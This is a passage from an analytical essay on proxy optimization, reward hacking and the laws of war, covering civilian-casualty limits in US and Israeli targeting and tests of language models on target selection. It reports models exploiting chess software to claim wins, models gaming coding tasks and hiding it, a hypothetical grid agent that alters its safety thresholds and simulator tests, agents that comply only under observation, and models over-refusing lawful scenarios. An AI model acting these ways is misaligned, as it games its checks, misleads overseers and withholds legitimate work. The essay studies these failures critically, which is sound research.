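A measure can also track its goal within the range people have observed and fail outside it. Suppose the navy has records from weeks with two to ten warships in the strait, and attacks fell with each extra ship. An optimizer that extrapolates this trend might recommend sixty. The rival has never seen sixty warships off its coast and could well take them for an invasion fleet. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change of regime. They distinguish it from cases where the relationship was always curved but planners fitted a straight line because the curve barely showed in the range they had seen. More weeks with two to ten warships could reveal a curve, but not how the rival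 would react to sixty.

The causal link between a measure and its goal breaks when someone acts on the measure instead of on what it reflects. Insurers charge more to cover ships in dangerous waters, so low premiums are a fairly good sign of a safe strait. But a government that makes low premiums its goal can subsidise them, and premiums will fall while the missile batteries threatening the strait remain. The link can also break without any misunderstanding. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind farms, where building many windmills in a windy place can itself change the wind, even if the builders' original measurements were correct.

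Rivals, unlike simulators and insurance markets, study a government's objectives. If the rival learns that the government is counting attacks, it can detain ships for "inspection" instead, or wait until the thirty days are up before attacking again. A government can also create adversaries among its own people by paying for results. Economists call this the cobra effect, after a story, probably a legend, that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The Colombian soldiers who planted guns on their victims did something similar.

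These mechanisms often occur together, but they need different fixes. A more accurate simulator reduces noise but doesn't help against a rival who has changed tactics, whereas secrecy might.

### A measure with two jobs

A secret measure also can't motivate anyone. Headquarters often uses a single number both to learn how a war is going and to make officers work harder. Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore modelled this double use in a 2015 article on performance measurement in military operations. In their model, the best measure for informing headquarters' decisions may be a bad one for motivating the people who fight, and vice versa. A poor choice can prolong a war.

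In an invented example, a count used to judge a war strategy rises in 80 per cent of months if the strategy is working and in 30 per cent if it is failing. A general who starts out undecided and sees three rises in a row can be about 95 per cent sure that the strategy works, assuming the months are independent. Then promotions start to depend on the count, and officers find ways to make it rise in 90 per cent of months whatever happens in the war. Three rises in a row are now equally likely whether the strategy is working or failing, so they are no longer evidence of either. If it is failing, the general still has a 73 per cent chance of seeing them. If he reads them in the old way, he will be about 95 per cent sure that the strategy works and will probably ask for more troops.

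The general could correct for this if he knew how much the rewards had changed the count. To learn that, he would need another source that nobody's career depended on, such as defectors' accounts or captured documents. The same problem can arise when a company trains an AI model on a score and then presents the higher score as evidence that the model has improved.

### Emptying the strait

All the figures so far have contained some error or manipulation, but an optimizer can go wrong with accurate figures too. Suppose the government compares escorts with a public warning telling merchant ships to stay away.

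| Policy | Transits a month | Attacks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Escort the ships | 280 | 3 |
| Warn ships away | 20 | 0 |

If the objective is to minimise attacks, the optimizer chooses the warning, which keeps ships out of the strait. The objective leaves out the reason for protecting the ships, which was to let them pass.

The obvious repair is to count attacks per transit, but this doesn't work. Escorts have about one attack per hundred transits, and the warning still has none. The staff could instead score each policy as

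transits − w × attacks

where w is the number of transits that one attack cancels out. Escorts then score 280 − 3w and the warning scores 20, so escorts win only if w is below about 87. A humane official who sets w at 100 will empty the strait again. That could even be the right decision, if each attack kills enough sailors.

Even with a good value for w, the objective leaves out the price of oil, the confidence of allies and the risk of a wider war. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed what happens when an objective always leaves something out. In their model, people want more of each of several things, but the objective covers only some of them. All of these things draw on limited resources, so gains in one eventually require losses in another. The optimizer pursues the same objective indefinitely.

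They proved that if the optimizer settles on a final state, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose some omitted thing were still above its minimum. The optimizer could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the objective includes, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have reached its final state.

Reaching the minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, so the main theorem adds the condition that moving the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the available resources or make people worse off. This happens, for example, when further gains in something matter less and less relative to the resources they use. Under that condition, pursuing any incomplete objective eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided that the omitted things can fall far enough. This holds whichever things the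 objective covers and whichever optimization method the system uses.

### Which of these assumptions fit a state?

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks the theorem picks out the wrong condition. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two goods, x and y, whose total value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero. Each further unit of either takes twice the resources of the last, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. In the strait, x might be safe passage and y the fleet's readiness elsewhere. If both start at 3, the total is 6, and maximising x alone brings x to about 4.25 and y to zero, which is a clear loss. If both start at 2, the total is 4, and the same result is a slight improvement. The harm from neglecting y is limited because y can't fall below zero.

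Neth therefore finds the theorem too weak, because it proves harm only where the things an objective omits can decrease a great deal. He also finds it too strong, because it rules out any scale of value with a worst possible outcome, even though over-optimization can obviously do harm on such a scale. Under the simpler test he proposes, maximising an objective will eventually be worse than doing nothing if the objective omits something we now have some of, and losing all of it would leave us worse off than today whatever else we gained.

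Peace with a nuclear-armed rival easily passes that test, because no amount of safe shipping would make up for losing that peace completely. This seems a better reason to worry about statecraft than harm "without limit", a phrase that doesn't quite fit because a country can be destroyed only once.

The assumption that resources are shared is also safe, since escorts, patrols elsewhere and emergency reserves compete for the same warships, and every crisis competes for the president's time. The assumption that the objective leaves something out is safe too, because no ministry has written down everything it cares about. The assumption of a fixed objective fits less well, since a government can revise what it rewards, as Ukraine does. In the model, the optimizer can also change the world as far as resources allow, whereas parliaments, allies and enemies usually stop a state long before it reaches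 that limit.

Not every gain makes something else worse. A good settlement with the rival could reduce attacks and free the warships for other work. While gains like that remain available, even a very incomplete objective can do good, and the people using it will have good reason to trust it. The theorem concerns the long run and does not include an estimate of when such gains run out.

### What happens when an AI learns from a proxy

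AI researchers can observe when a measure stops tracking its goal by running experiments in which they know the true score. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true ones. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller models on these labels to predict its preferences. These smaller models served as proxies. The researchers then optimized answers against a proxy and checked them with the large model.

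The proxy's score kept climbing, while the true score rose, reached a peak and fell. When the system wrote many answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the true gain R followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the system's original behaviour, α is how fast the true score improves at first, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers found this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, gave a similar curve with a slower decline. Ordinary bell-curve noise can't make the true score fall, so something else must have caused the decline, perhaps an error with a heavier tail like the fault in the simulator.

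More training data for the proxy led to better true scores and less over-optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the original behaviour (the square of Gao's d), then the achievable gain grows roughly as

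√min(log M, K)

So K should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller K gives up improvements the data could support, and a larger one risks over-optimizing. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter judge, and the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

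This helps developers whose main problem is too little data. It helps much less with the strait, because these experiments define the judge's preferences as the truth. Officials who compare plans for the strait may all ignore the deaths along the rival's coast, and collecting more of their comparisons would train a model to ignore those deaths more reliably.

### Cheating at chess and changing the tests

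Existing models also exploit flaws in the tasks people give them, like the coding models described earlier that altered their tests. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which reasoning models were told to win against a chess engine. Once OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had determined that they couldn't win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. Neth cites 2025 research in which language models gamed coding and problem-solving tasks and obscured what they had done.

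The chess result can be read as plain obedience, since the models were told to win and did, though any human player would have understood that the rules applied. The case resembles the emptied strait on a smaller scale, except that the models found the gap in the instruction themselves.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that developers can usually fix the objective afterwards. They worry about the same behaviour in more capable systems that control more. In their hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and modifies the simulator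 so that the tests still pass. It scores well on both measures until there is a major blackout.

An incompetent agent couldn't do this, because it would struggle to get even one change to the code accepted. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Describing a single safe outcome in full might take terabytes. Because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, the designers would also need to list alternatives, perhaps millions.

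The main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People generalise much better than that. A government, for example, can rule out countless outcomes by forbidding nuclear war. Marklund and colleagues consider groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that the difficulty remains if reaching a group is about as hard as reaching any one outcome in it. That condition seems unlikely to hold for a broad group such as "no war this year", which a government can usually achieve. But the outcomes in that group aren't equally good, so the government would still have a lot to specify.

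### Does an unknown breaking point justify a cap?

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI. They argue that training never fully achieves its stated objective, and that the stated objective never fully captures what the developers intended. Nobody can specify that intention precisely enough to measure the gap, so nobody can tell whether the gap has the thin tail that makes hard optimization safe. Since developers can't know in advance where the measure will stop tracking the goal, they should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can learn.

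Much of this argument is convincing for the national interest, which is very hard to state as a precise formula. The argument is weaker when it moves from not knowing the tail to treating harm as the plausible default. Maier and colleagues reason that the gap can grow in any of the many directions the objective ignores. That's a fair guess, but the results on tails cover particular families of distributions, and nobody has measured the tail for plans to reopen a strait.

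A bigger difficulty is deciding where to put the cap. It only helps if it is below the breaking point, and nobody can be sure of that without knowing where the breaking point is. With the faulty simulator, 100 plans was much better than 1,000, but the staff could only have known this if they knew how often the fault occurs. Ten plans would be safer, but would give up most of the benefit if the simulator has no such fault. The same difficulty limits a result that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. They proved that, under a mild condition, some objective combined with some limited amount of optimization beats the starting point, but the proof doesn't identify the right amount for an objective that a ministry already has.

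The words "in advance" also matter, because a proxy can be replaced later. Neth suggests pursuing the best available proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. People can do this without knowing the true score, as long as they can tell whether it is rising or falling. He admits that this is often hard, because harm may arrive late or have some other cause, and that the AI has to let people switch it off. A strike on the rival's coast could also take the government past the breaking point before anyone could stop.

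Not knowing when a measure will stop tracking its goal justifies caution, but how much depends on the decision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that pursuing a proxy reliably helps near the starting point if the proxy covers the things people currently care about most and the optimizer doesn't waste resources. The guarantee stops holding as the world changes, so people have to revise the proxy before the optimizer makes it obsolete. Pursuing a measure is also safer if huge errors are very rare and nobody gains by distorting it.

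Rerouting escorts each night meets most of these conditions. Each change is small, the navy knows by morning whether the ships arrived, and it can go back to the old route the next night. An AI agent could probably search quite hard for better routes without much danger, at least until the rival starts predicting them. Bombing the batteries is a large and irreversible step, and its worst effects might not appear for years. A staff that searched 10,000 strike plans for the highest score would have very little reason to trust the plan it picked.

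## Can the laws of war be written into the objective?

Some of those 10,000 strike plans would probably be illegal, and a search that scores only safe passages wouldn't screen them out. The laws of war look like the easiest limits to add to an objective, because governments have already argued over the wording and published it. Some govern when a state may use force, and others govern how it may fight. A government that tells an AI to "protect the national interest" normally assumes that both kinds of law apply but doesn't say so.

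### Rules that a security objective takes for granted

The United Nations Charter bans states from using force against one another, except in self-defence if an armed attack occurs or when the Security Council authorises it. So before anyone strikes the batteries along the strait, somebody has to decide whether harassing merchant ships amounts to an armed attack.

In October 1987, a missile hit an American-flagged tanker off Kuwait. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms, then attacked more platforms in 1988 after a mine damaged an American warship. It claimed self-defence both times. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the claim, partly because the evidence did not establish that Iran was responsible for the missile or the mine. The court left open whether mining a single warship could justify self-defence. An AI that needed to know in 1987 whether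 such attacks were lawful self-defence would have had to wait sixteen years for a partial answer.

A government also needs authority under its own law to use force. The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered strikes without asking Congress, and lawyers disagree about how much force they may use on their own authority. Germany generally requires its parliament to approve armed deployments abroad. Two allies could therefore join the same strike when only one of them has authority to do so under its own law.

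Once fighting starts, the main written rules are in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never ratified it, though both accept the basic duties of distinction and proportionality as customary law. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, sets out three of its principles:

- Distinction: armed forces may attack combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects.
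- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Precautions: planners must take all feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimise it.

Distinction forbids attacks on civilian targets whatever the gain, so it looks like the easiest rule to program, but somebody still has to classify the targets. Suppose a radar on the rival's coast guides both ferries and missiles. People call such things "dual-use", but the Pentagon's law of war manual has no such category, so the radar is either a military objective or it isn't. It is one only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and whether it meets each condition can change within a week.

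### Comparing a missile battery with people's lives

Proportionality is harder, because it requires weighing civilian deaths, injuries and wrecked homes against a military advantage, such as disabling an artillery battery. These have no common unit, and the protocol bans "excessive" harm without giving a ratio.

In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh civilian deaths against military advantage in the same way, and thought commanders with different backgrounds might disagree too. It suggested leaving the judgement to a "reasonable military commander". Three years later, in the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo, the tribunal's judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's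 position could have expected. Under that test, a commander who kills forty people has not necessarily broken the rule if careful checks gave every reason to expect two deaths.

This works tolerably well for judging people, because courts can condemn the worst attacks and leave a wide middle range to commanders' judgment. An optimizer has to rank the plans in that middle range, where the law offers very little guidance, and there are far too few court decisions to train a model on.

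### A price or a limit

Suppose the planning staff rate each plan's military advantage in points. They could then charge a penalty for civilian deaths:

score = A − w × H

A is the advantage, H is the number of civilian deaths they expect, and w is the number of points deducted for each death. Or they could set a hard limit, rejecting any plan with H above a threshold and choosing the remaining plan with the highest A. Here are three invented plans for the batteries, with w set at 2 and the limit at 30.

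| Plan | Advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Score with the penalty | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small strike at night | 100 | 5 | 90 | Yes |
| Larger strike by day | 140 | 29 | 82 | Yes |
| Strike on the whole coast | 900 | 290 | 320 | No |

Under the penalty alone, the strike on the whole coast wins, because its advantage outweighs the penalty for 290 deaths. Raising w to 3 would make the small night strike win. But if an officer then rated the advantage of hitting the whole coast at 2,000 points, that plan would win again. No fixed value of w rules a plan out permanently, and the people who want a strike usually have a say in rating its advantage. The protocol's words "concrete and direct" give some protection, because they exclude vague hopes, such as frightening the rival out of future wars, that could otherwise justify almost anything.

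Like the penalty, the law tolerates more harm for a greater advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether there is any limit to that harm. In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that civilian losses should never be extensive. Many military lawyers reply that the protocol bans excessive losses, not extensive ones.

With the limit alone, the optimizer selects the larger strike by day. Below the threshold, deaths don't lower the score, so this strike scores 40 points more despite causing 24 more deaths. A planner who chose it would struggle to claim to have minimised civilian harm. With both the penalty and the limit, the optimizer selects the small strike at night, which seems the most sensible result.

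The limit stops working if the staff divide the strike on the whole coast into ten strikes, each worth 90 points with 29 expected deaths. Each strike passes the limit of 30 and scores 32 after the penalty. Together they score 320 with 290 expected deaths, exactly as before, and easily beat the small night strike. A search that can vary the size of a strike will find this division even if nobody intends it.

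The staff could count deaths over a whole operation, but someone would then have to define the operation. When Britain and several other states ratified the protocol, they declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. A planner who measures advantage over the whole attack should surely count deaths over the whole attack too.

Both encodings also depend on estimates, so the lucky-plan problem applies here too. Suppose a hundred possible strikes would each kill 35 civilians, and the estimates of those deaths are normally distributed around 35 with a standard deviation of 10. About 31 of the strikes would pass a limit of 30, although all of them exceed it.

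### What the American numbers authorised

For years the United States used numerical limits on civilian casualties, called non-combatant casualty cut-off values. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily how they began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into his car. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because four people near him might be civilians. Gersten insisted they were bodyguards. Omar drove away. Months later Central Command, which ran the war, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. If the limit was six and there were four people by the car, the commander could proceed and the lawyer could "stand down".

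That's one participant's account, and he disliked the lawyers' role. But if he is right, the cut-off began largely as a way to let strikes go ahead.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorise any strike expected to cause more than thirty civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Off Target: The Conduct of the War and Civilian Casualties in Iraq* (2003). A New York Times account, carried in Dawn's *US used UN resolutions cover to attack Iraq*, described the same rule in terms of deaths, which is a looser limit if "casualties" included the wounded. Commanders proposed more than fifty such strikes, and all were approved. A Central Command official gave Human Rights Watch a smaller list of 24 to 28 high-casualty targets, of which American forces hit twenty. That list may have covered only strikes planned before the war.

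So the figure of 30 determined who had to approve the strike and wasn't a hard limit on deaths. Whoever approved it still had to judge proportionality, since 29 deaths could be too many for a minor target and 31 could be acceptable for a major one.

Later numbers worked similarly. Drinkall, citing a legal scholar's synthesis of leaked documents and testimony, gives a reported figure of 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. By April 2016, the American commander fighting the Islamic State could order strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians without Central Command's prior approval, according to a USA Today report cited in Common Dreams' *Hidden Costs of US Air War* (2016). Numbers also varied with the target. Gersten recalled 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Such a list is a rough exchange rate between military advantage and civilian lives, set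 in steps.

Approval was easy to get. Gersten described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a value of 15. He said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best.

The Pentagon dropped the cut-offs in 2018, and a spokesman said it had not found them "effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, distrusted them because his team had estimated civilian numbers from old census figures and the military rarely compared its predictions with the number of people it actually killed. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted in the building, killing more than a hundred civilians. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, so no threshold on expected civilian deaths would have stopped it.

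Chris Woods of Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, still wanted the cut-offs restored. He saw strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to fewer civilian deaths, particularly when commanders had no troops on the ground and little contact with the population. David Deptula, a retired general, thought a cut-off of zero went well beyond what the law requires and gave the enemy more time to commit atrocities. Both could be right, since a limit might save people near the target but prolong a war that kills others.

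Some critics called the cut-off itself a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, argued that this charge fails because of the state of mind that the International Criminal Court's statute requires for a conviction. That seems right about the number alone, but it doesn't settle whether any particular strike under it was lawful.

### Twenty civilians a strike in Gaza

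*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reported on an order that Israel's military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack. The order authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike and to pursue the lowest-ranking fighters as well as commanders. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more.

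Officers still had to conclude that each strike was proportionate. The order set how much risk to civilians they could accept without asking a superior, and the limit of 20 was not absolute. Senior generals, or sometimes politicians, occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than a hundred civilians. But a limit that stays the same whether the target is a senior commander or a new recruit can't represent what "excessive" means in both cases.

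A second order the next night allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. A daily limit is the obvious fix for the problem of ten strikes that endanger 29 civilians each. Israeli officials called the order a precaution meant to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law of war scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. An optimizer that maximised military advantage would treat it that way, because it would have no reason to stay below the limit. The military removed the daily limit two days later, after which officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

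Kingsley also reported that officers often had no time for close surveillance, so they estimated the number of people in a building using a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. If the model indicated that half of a neighbourhood had left, they assumed half of each building's residents had left too. Power cuts stop phone use whether or not residents have left, and three officers said the model did not account for how people crowd together in wartime. Both errors would make a building look emptier than it was.

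The Israeli military told the Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October, but that its forces had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict unprecedented, citing the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and the group's practice of hiding among civilians. It had earlier told the Guardian that its procedures require it to assess military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, that it does not make these assessments "categorically", and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive.

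The two accounts differ less over what the orders allowed than over how officers used them. An officer who weighed each target would have treated 20 only as the point at which he had to ask for permission, but one under pressure to find new targets every day could easily have assumed that any number up to 20 was acceptable. The Times interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and officials, most of them anonymously, and some described commanders who tried hard to keep to the old standards, but outsiders can't check each decision. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly says that nobody can fully assess the role of the reported targeting software without access to it.

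### Who should make the judgement?

The ICRC holds that the law of war places its duties on people, and that commanders must make the judgements it requires themselves, even if they use information from a machine. Drinkall quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". An officer who approves an AI's recommendation to bomb a refugee camp may have broken the law, although the AI, strictly speaking, has not.

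Computers can still help. In 2003 the Air Force was already using software to find the weapon, fuse, angle of attack and time of day that would have the most effect on the target with the fewest civilian casualties. This is a search with a good objective, and it probably saved many lives. In 2013 Schmitt and his colleague Jeffrey Thurnher argued that an autonomous weapon could estimate civilian casualties itself and compare the estimates with limits that people had set in advance for each kind of target. Sassòli himself has argued for making proportionality more objective, which would help human commanders too.

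The argument for computation is convincing for civilian harm, where the software predicts blast and fragments, but weaker for military advantage. In April 2003 an American bomber dropped four bombs on a house in Baghdad where intelligence had placed Saddam Hussein, reportedly by tracing a satellite phone. The bombs were accurate to about 13 metres, but the phone's position was accurate only to about 100. The bombs killed an estimated eighteen civilians, and Hussein wasn't among the dead. The strike gained no military advantage, and better software for choosing bombs wouldn't have changed that.

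Somebody also has to set the limits that the software uses. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of making that decision themselves. By this reasoning, a contractor could estimate the 29 deaths in the table above but should have no say over the limit of 30 or the value of w. Generals set most of the real thresholds, and the public usually learned of them from journalists.

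### An AI that refuses illegal orders

Newer models allow an approach that uses no numbers. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building AI agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier scholars had mostly imagined translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read laws and reason about them as written, so nobody has to replace a word like "excessive" with a number such as 30.

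The best argument in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) concerns governments. A ruler who wants to commit a crime has always needed people to carry it out, and some of them refuse or reveal the plan. Agents that obey every instruction would remove that check. The paper therefore argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before giving them any official power.

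Critics have asked which laws this would cover. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online version of the idea, required compliance with a defined set of rules, not with every law. In the discussion, one reader objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true for a household robot, but not for an army, whose leaders may prefer to break the rule.

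Unclear law is a more serious difficulty. A law-following agent could reliably refuse to shoot prisoners, but the dispute over the Iranian oil platforms took judges years to decide. If the agent refuses whenever the law is unclear, it will refuse a large share of military operations. If it goes ahead whenever a competent lawyer could defend the order, it will refuse very little, because governments can nearly always find such a lawyer. If it defers to the government's own lawyers, it gives the government the same control that the Pentagon sought with "any lawful use". The agent could instead refuse clear violations and send contested cases to a named official, with the best arguments on both sides. That would keep the check on government where it matters most, though an agent making hundreds of small decisions at night couldn't refer many of them.

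Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into AI agents, since a capable agent might comply during tests and stop when oversight weakens. Supporters have not settled these questions either. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas without claiming a consensus.

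### How models did on the law of war

Drinkall tested how three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, chose targets in a simulated air war, running 30 simulations with each. In each simulation one model played six countries for 14 turns, and each country picked three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five military targets, five dual-use ones such as bridges and power stations, and five purely civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps.

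All three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, or about one in seventy actions if a simulation reached the maximum of 252. An evaluator who checked a few dozen decisions could easily miss them.

Drinkall assigned each kind of target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on a few recent attacks. The estimates ranged from 64 to 221 for civilian targets and from 5 to 30 for dual-use ones. A limit of 30 expected deaths per strike would have blocked every strike on a civilian target and allowed all of the around 15 to 17 strikes the models made on dual-use targets in each simulation. It would have blocked the hospital strikes for the wrong reason, their expected death toll, and would have allowed an attack on a hospital with ten patients.

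GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 were more than a year old when the study appeared, half of the available actions were strikes, and no human officers played the same game for comparison. So the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would do this in a real headquarters.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on single decisions in *WARBENCH* (2026). They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to act as the commander. They then measured how often the recommendations complied with each scenario's legal constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 per cent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop in the field complied only 31 to 38.5 per cent of the time. Compressing the weakest of them to save memory cut its compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

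Disproportionate force was the most common violation (38 per cent), followed by attacks on protected sites (27 per cent). The best models mostly made subtle errors of proportionality, while the small ones often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Models that identified more of the legal constraints broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues concluded that most violations came from overlooking a rule rather than disregarding it. Compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything, which takes almost no extra effort.

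Refusals were a poor proxy for lawfulness. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, yet Claude's answers complied with the law more often. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused one set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Drinkall describes another 2025 test, in which Mavi and colleagues gave models plainly unlawful orders and counted refusals. That is a reasonable check for the clearest crimes, but it can't show how a model handles an order that is lawful on some facts and unlawful on others.

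The 92 per cent also depends on who decided what the law required. Three military law experts turned each principle into a checklist, including one that compared military advantage with civilian harm using past cases. Three of the nine language models being tested then applied the checklists. Li and colleagues checked this method against human experts on 27 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts on 25 scenarios with the checklist and 21 without it. Across five models, removing the checklist lowered average agreement from 89 to 71 per cent and raised the share of lawful decisions wrongly judged unlawful from 6 to 20 per cent.

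The sample is small, but the difference is plausible. Models apply the law of war fairly well once experts have worked out what it requires in a given kind of case, and noticeably worse when the models have to work that out themselves. Each scenario took three to five hours of checking and expert annotation. A government could do that for a planned strike on the batteries, but not for every decision an agent makes during a night in the strait.

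## How would an AI know the limits that nobody states?

Governments have written down the law of war, but many other limits on how a state pursues its interests appear in no document. If a minister tells an officer to reopen a strait, the officer may find no regulation against lying to the country's closest ally about who fired first, but probably doesn't need one to know not to do it. An AI given the same instruction would have to work out for itself that the limit exists.

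### Why nobody writes a complete contract

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. An employer could in theory write a complete contract that set the worker's reward for every action in every situation, but real contracts leave gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares those gaps with the ones in an AI's objective. One example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane has wiped out the crop.

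Most of their reasons for such gaps also apply to a government instructing an AI. Officials can't foresee everything that might happen in a strait, and writing down even what they can foresee would take too long. No one could enforce a term about an ally's trust, because trust is too hard to observe. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

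People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because she knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and because she would feel ashamed.

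Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think an AI needs the same ability to predict what a community would treat as wrong. They don't propose a fixed list of norms, because norms depend too much on context. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody minds if the vase breaks, unless the patients consider it sacred and believe breaking it will anger the gods.

This is a good account of how a competent officer fills the gaps in an order, but it's harder to apply to foreign policy. The worker and her employer usually belong to one community, and a court can settle their disputes. A state has to deal with its own public, its allies and its rivals, who often disagree about which actions are wrong, and there may be no court that all of them accept.

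Secret actions are a harder case. An AI that avoids only what it expects others to punish will not avoid an act it expects to stay secret. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer a partial answer, noting that people also feel guilt when they only imagine being judged. An AI could similarly treat an action as worse whenever it predicts that people would condemn it. Before acting covertly, it would have to consider what an ally would think if the ally found out, however unlikely that is.

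### A bomber plan that left out the crews

In 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation it funded, to design a first strike on the Soviets. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) describes how Edwin Paxson's team looked for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage for a fixed budget of money and nuclear material. The team evaluated more than 400,000 combinations. In 1950 it finished its chosen plan, which was to send a huge number of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys without nuclear weapons. The Soviets would shoot down many of the planes, but enough would get through.

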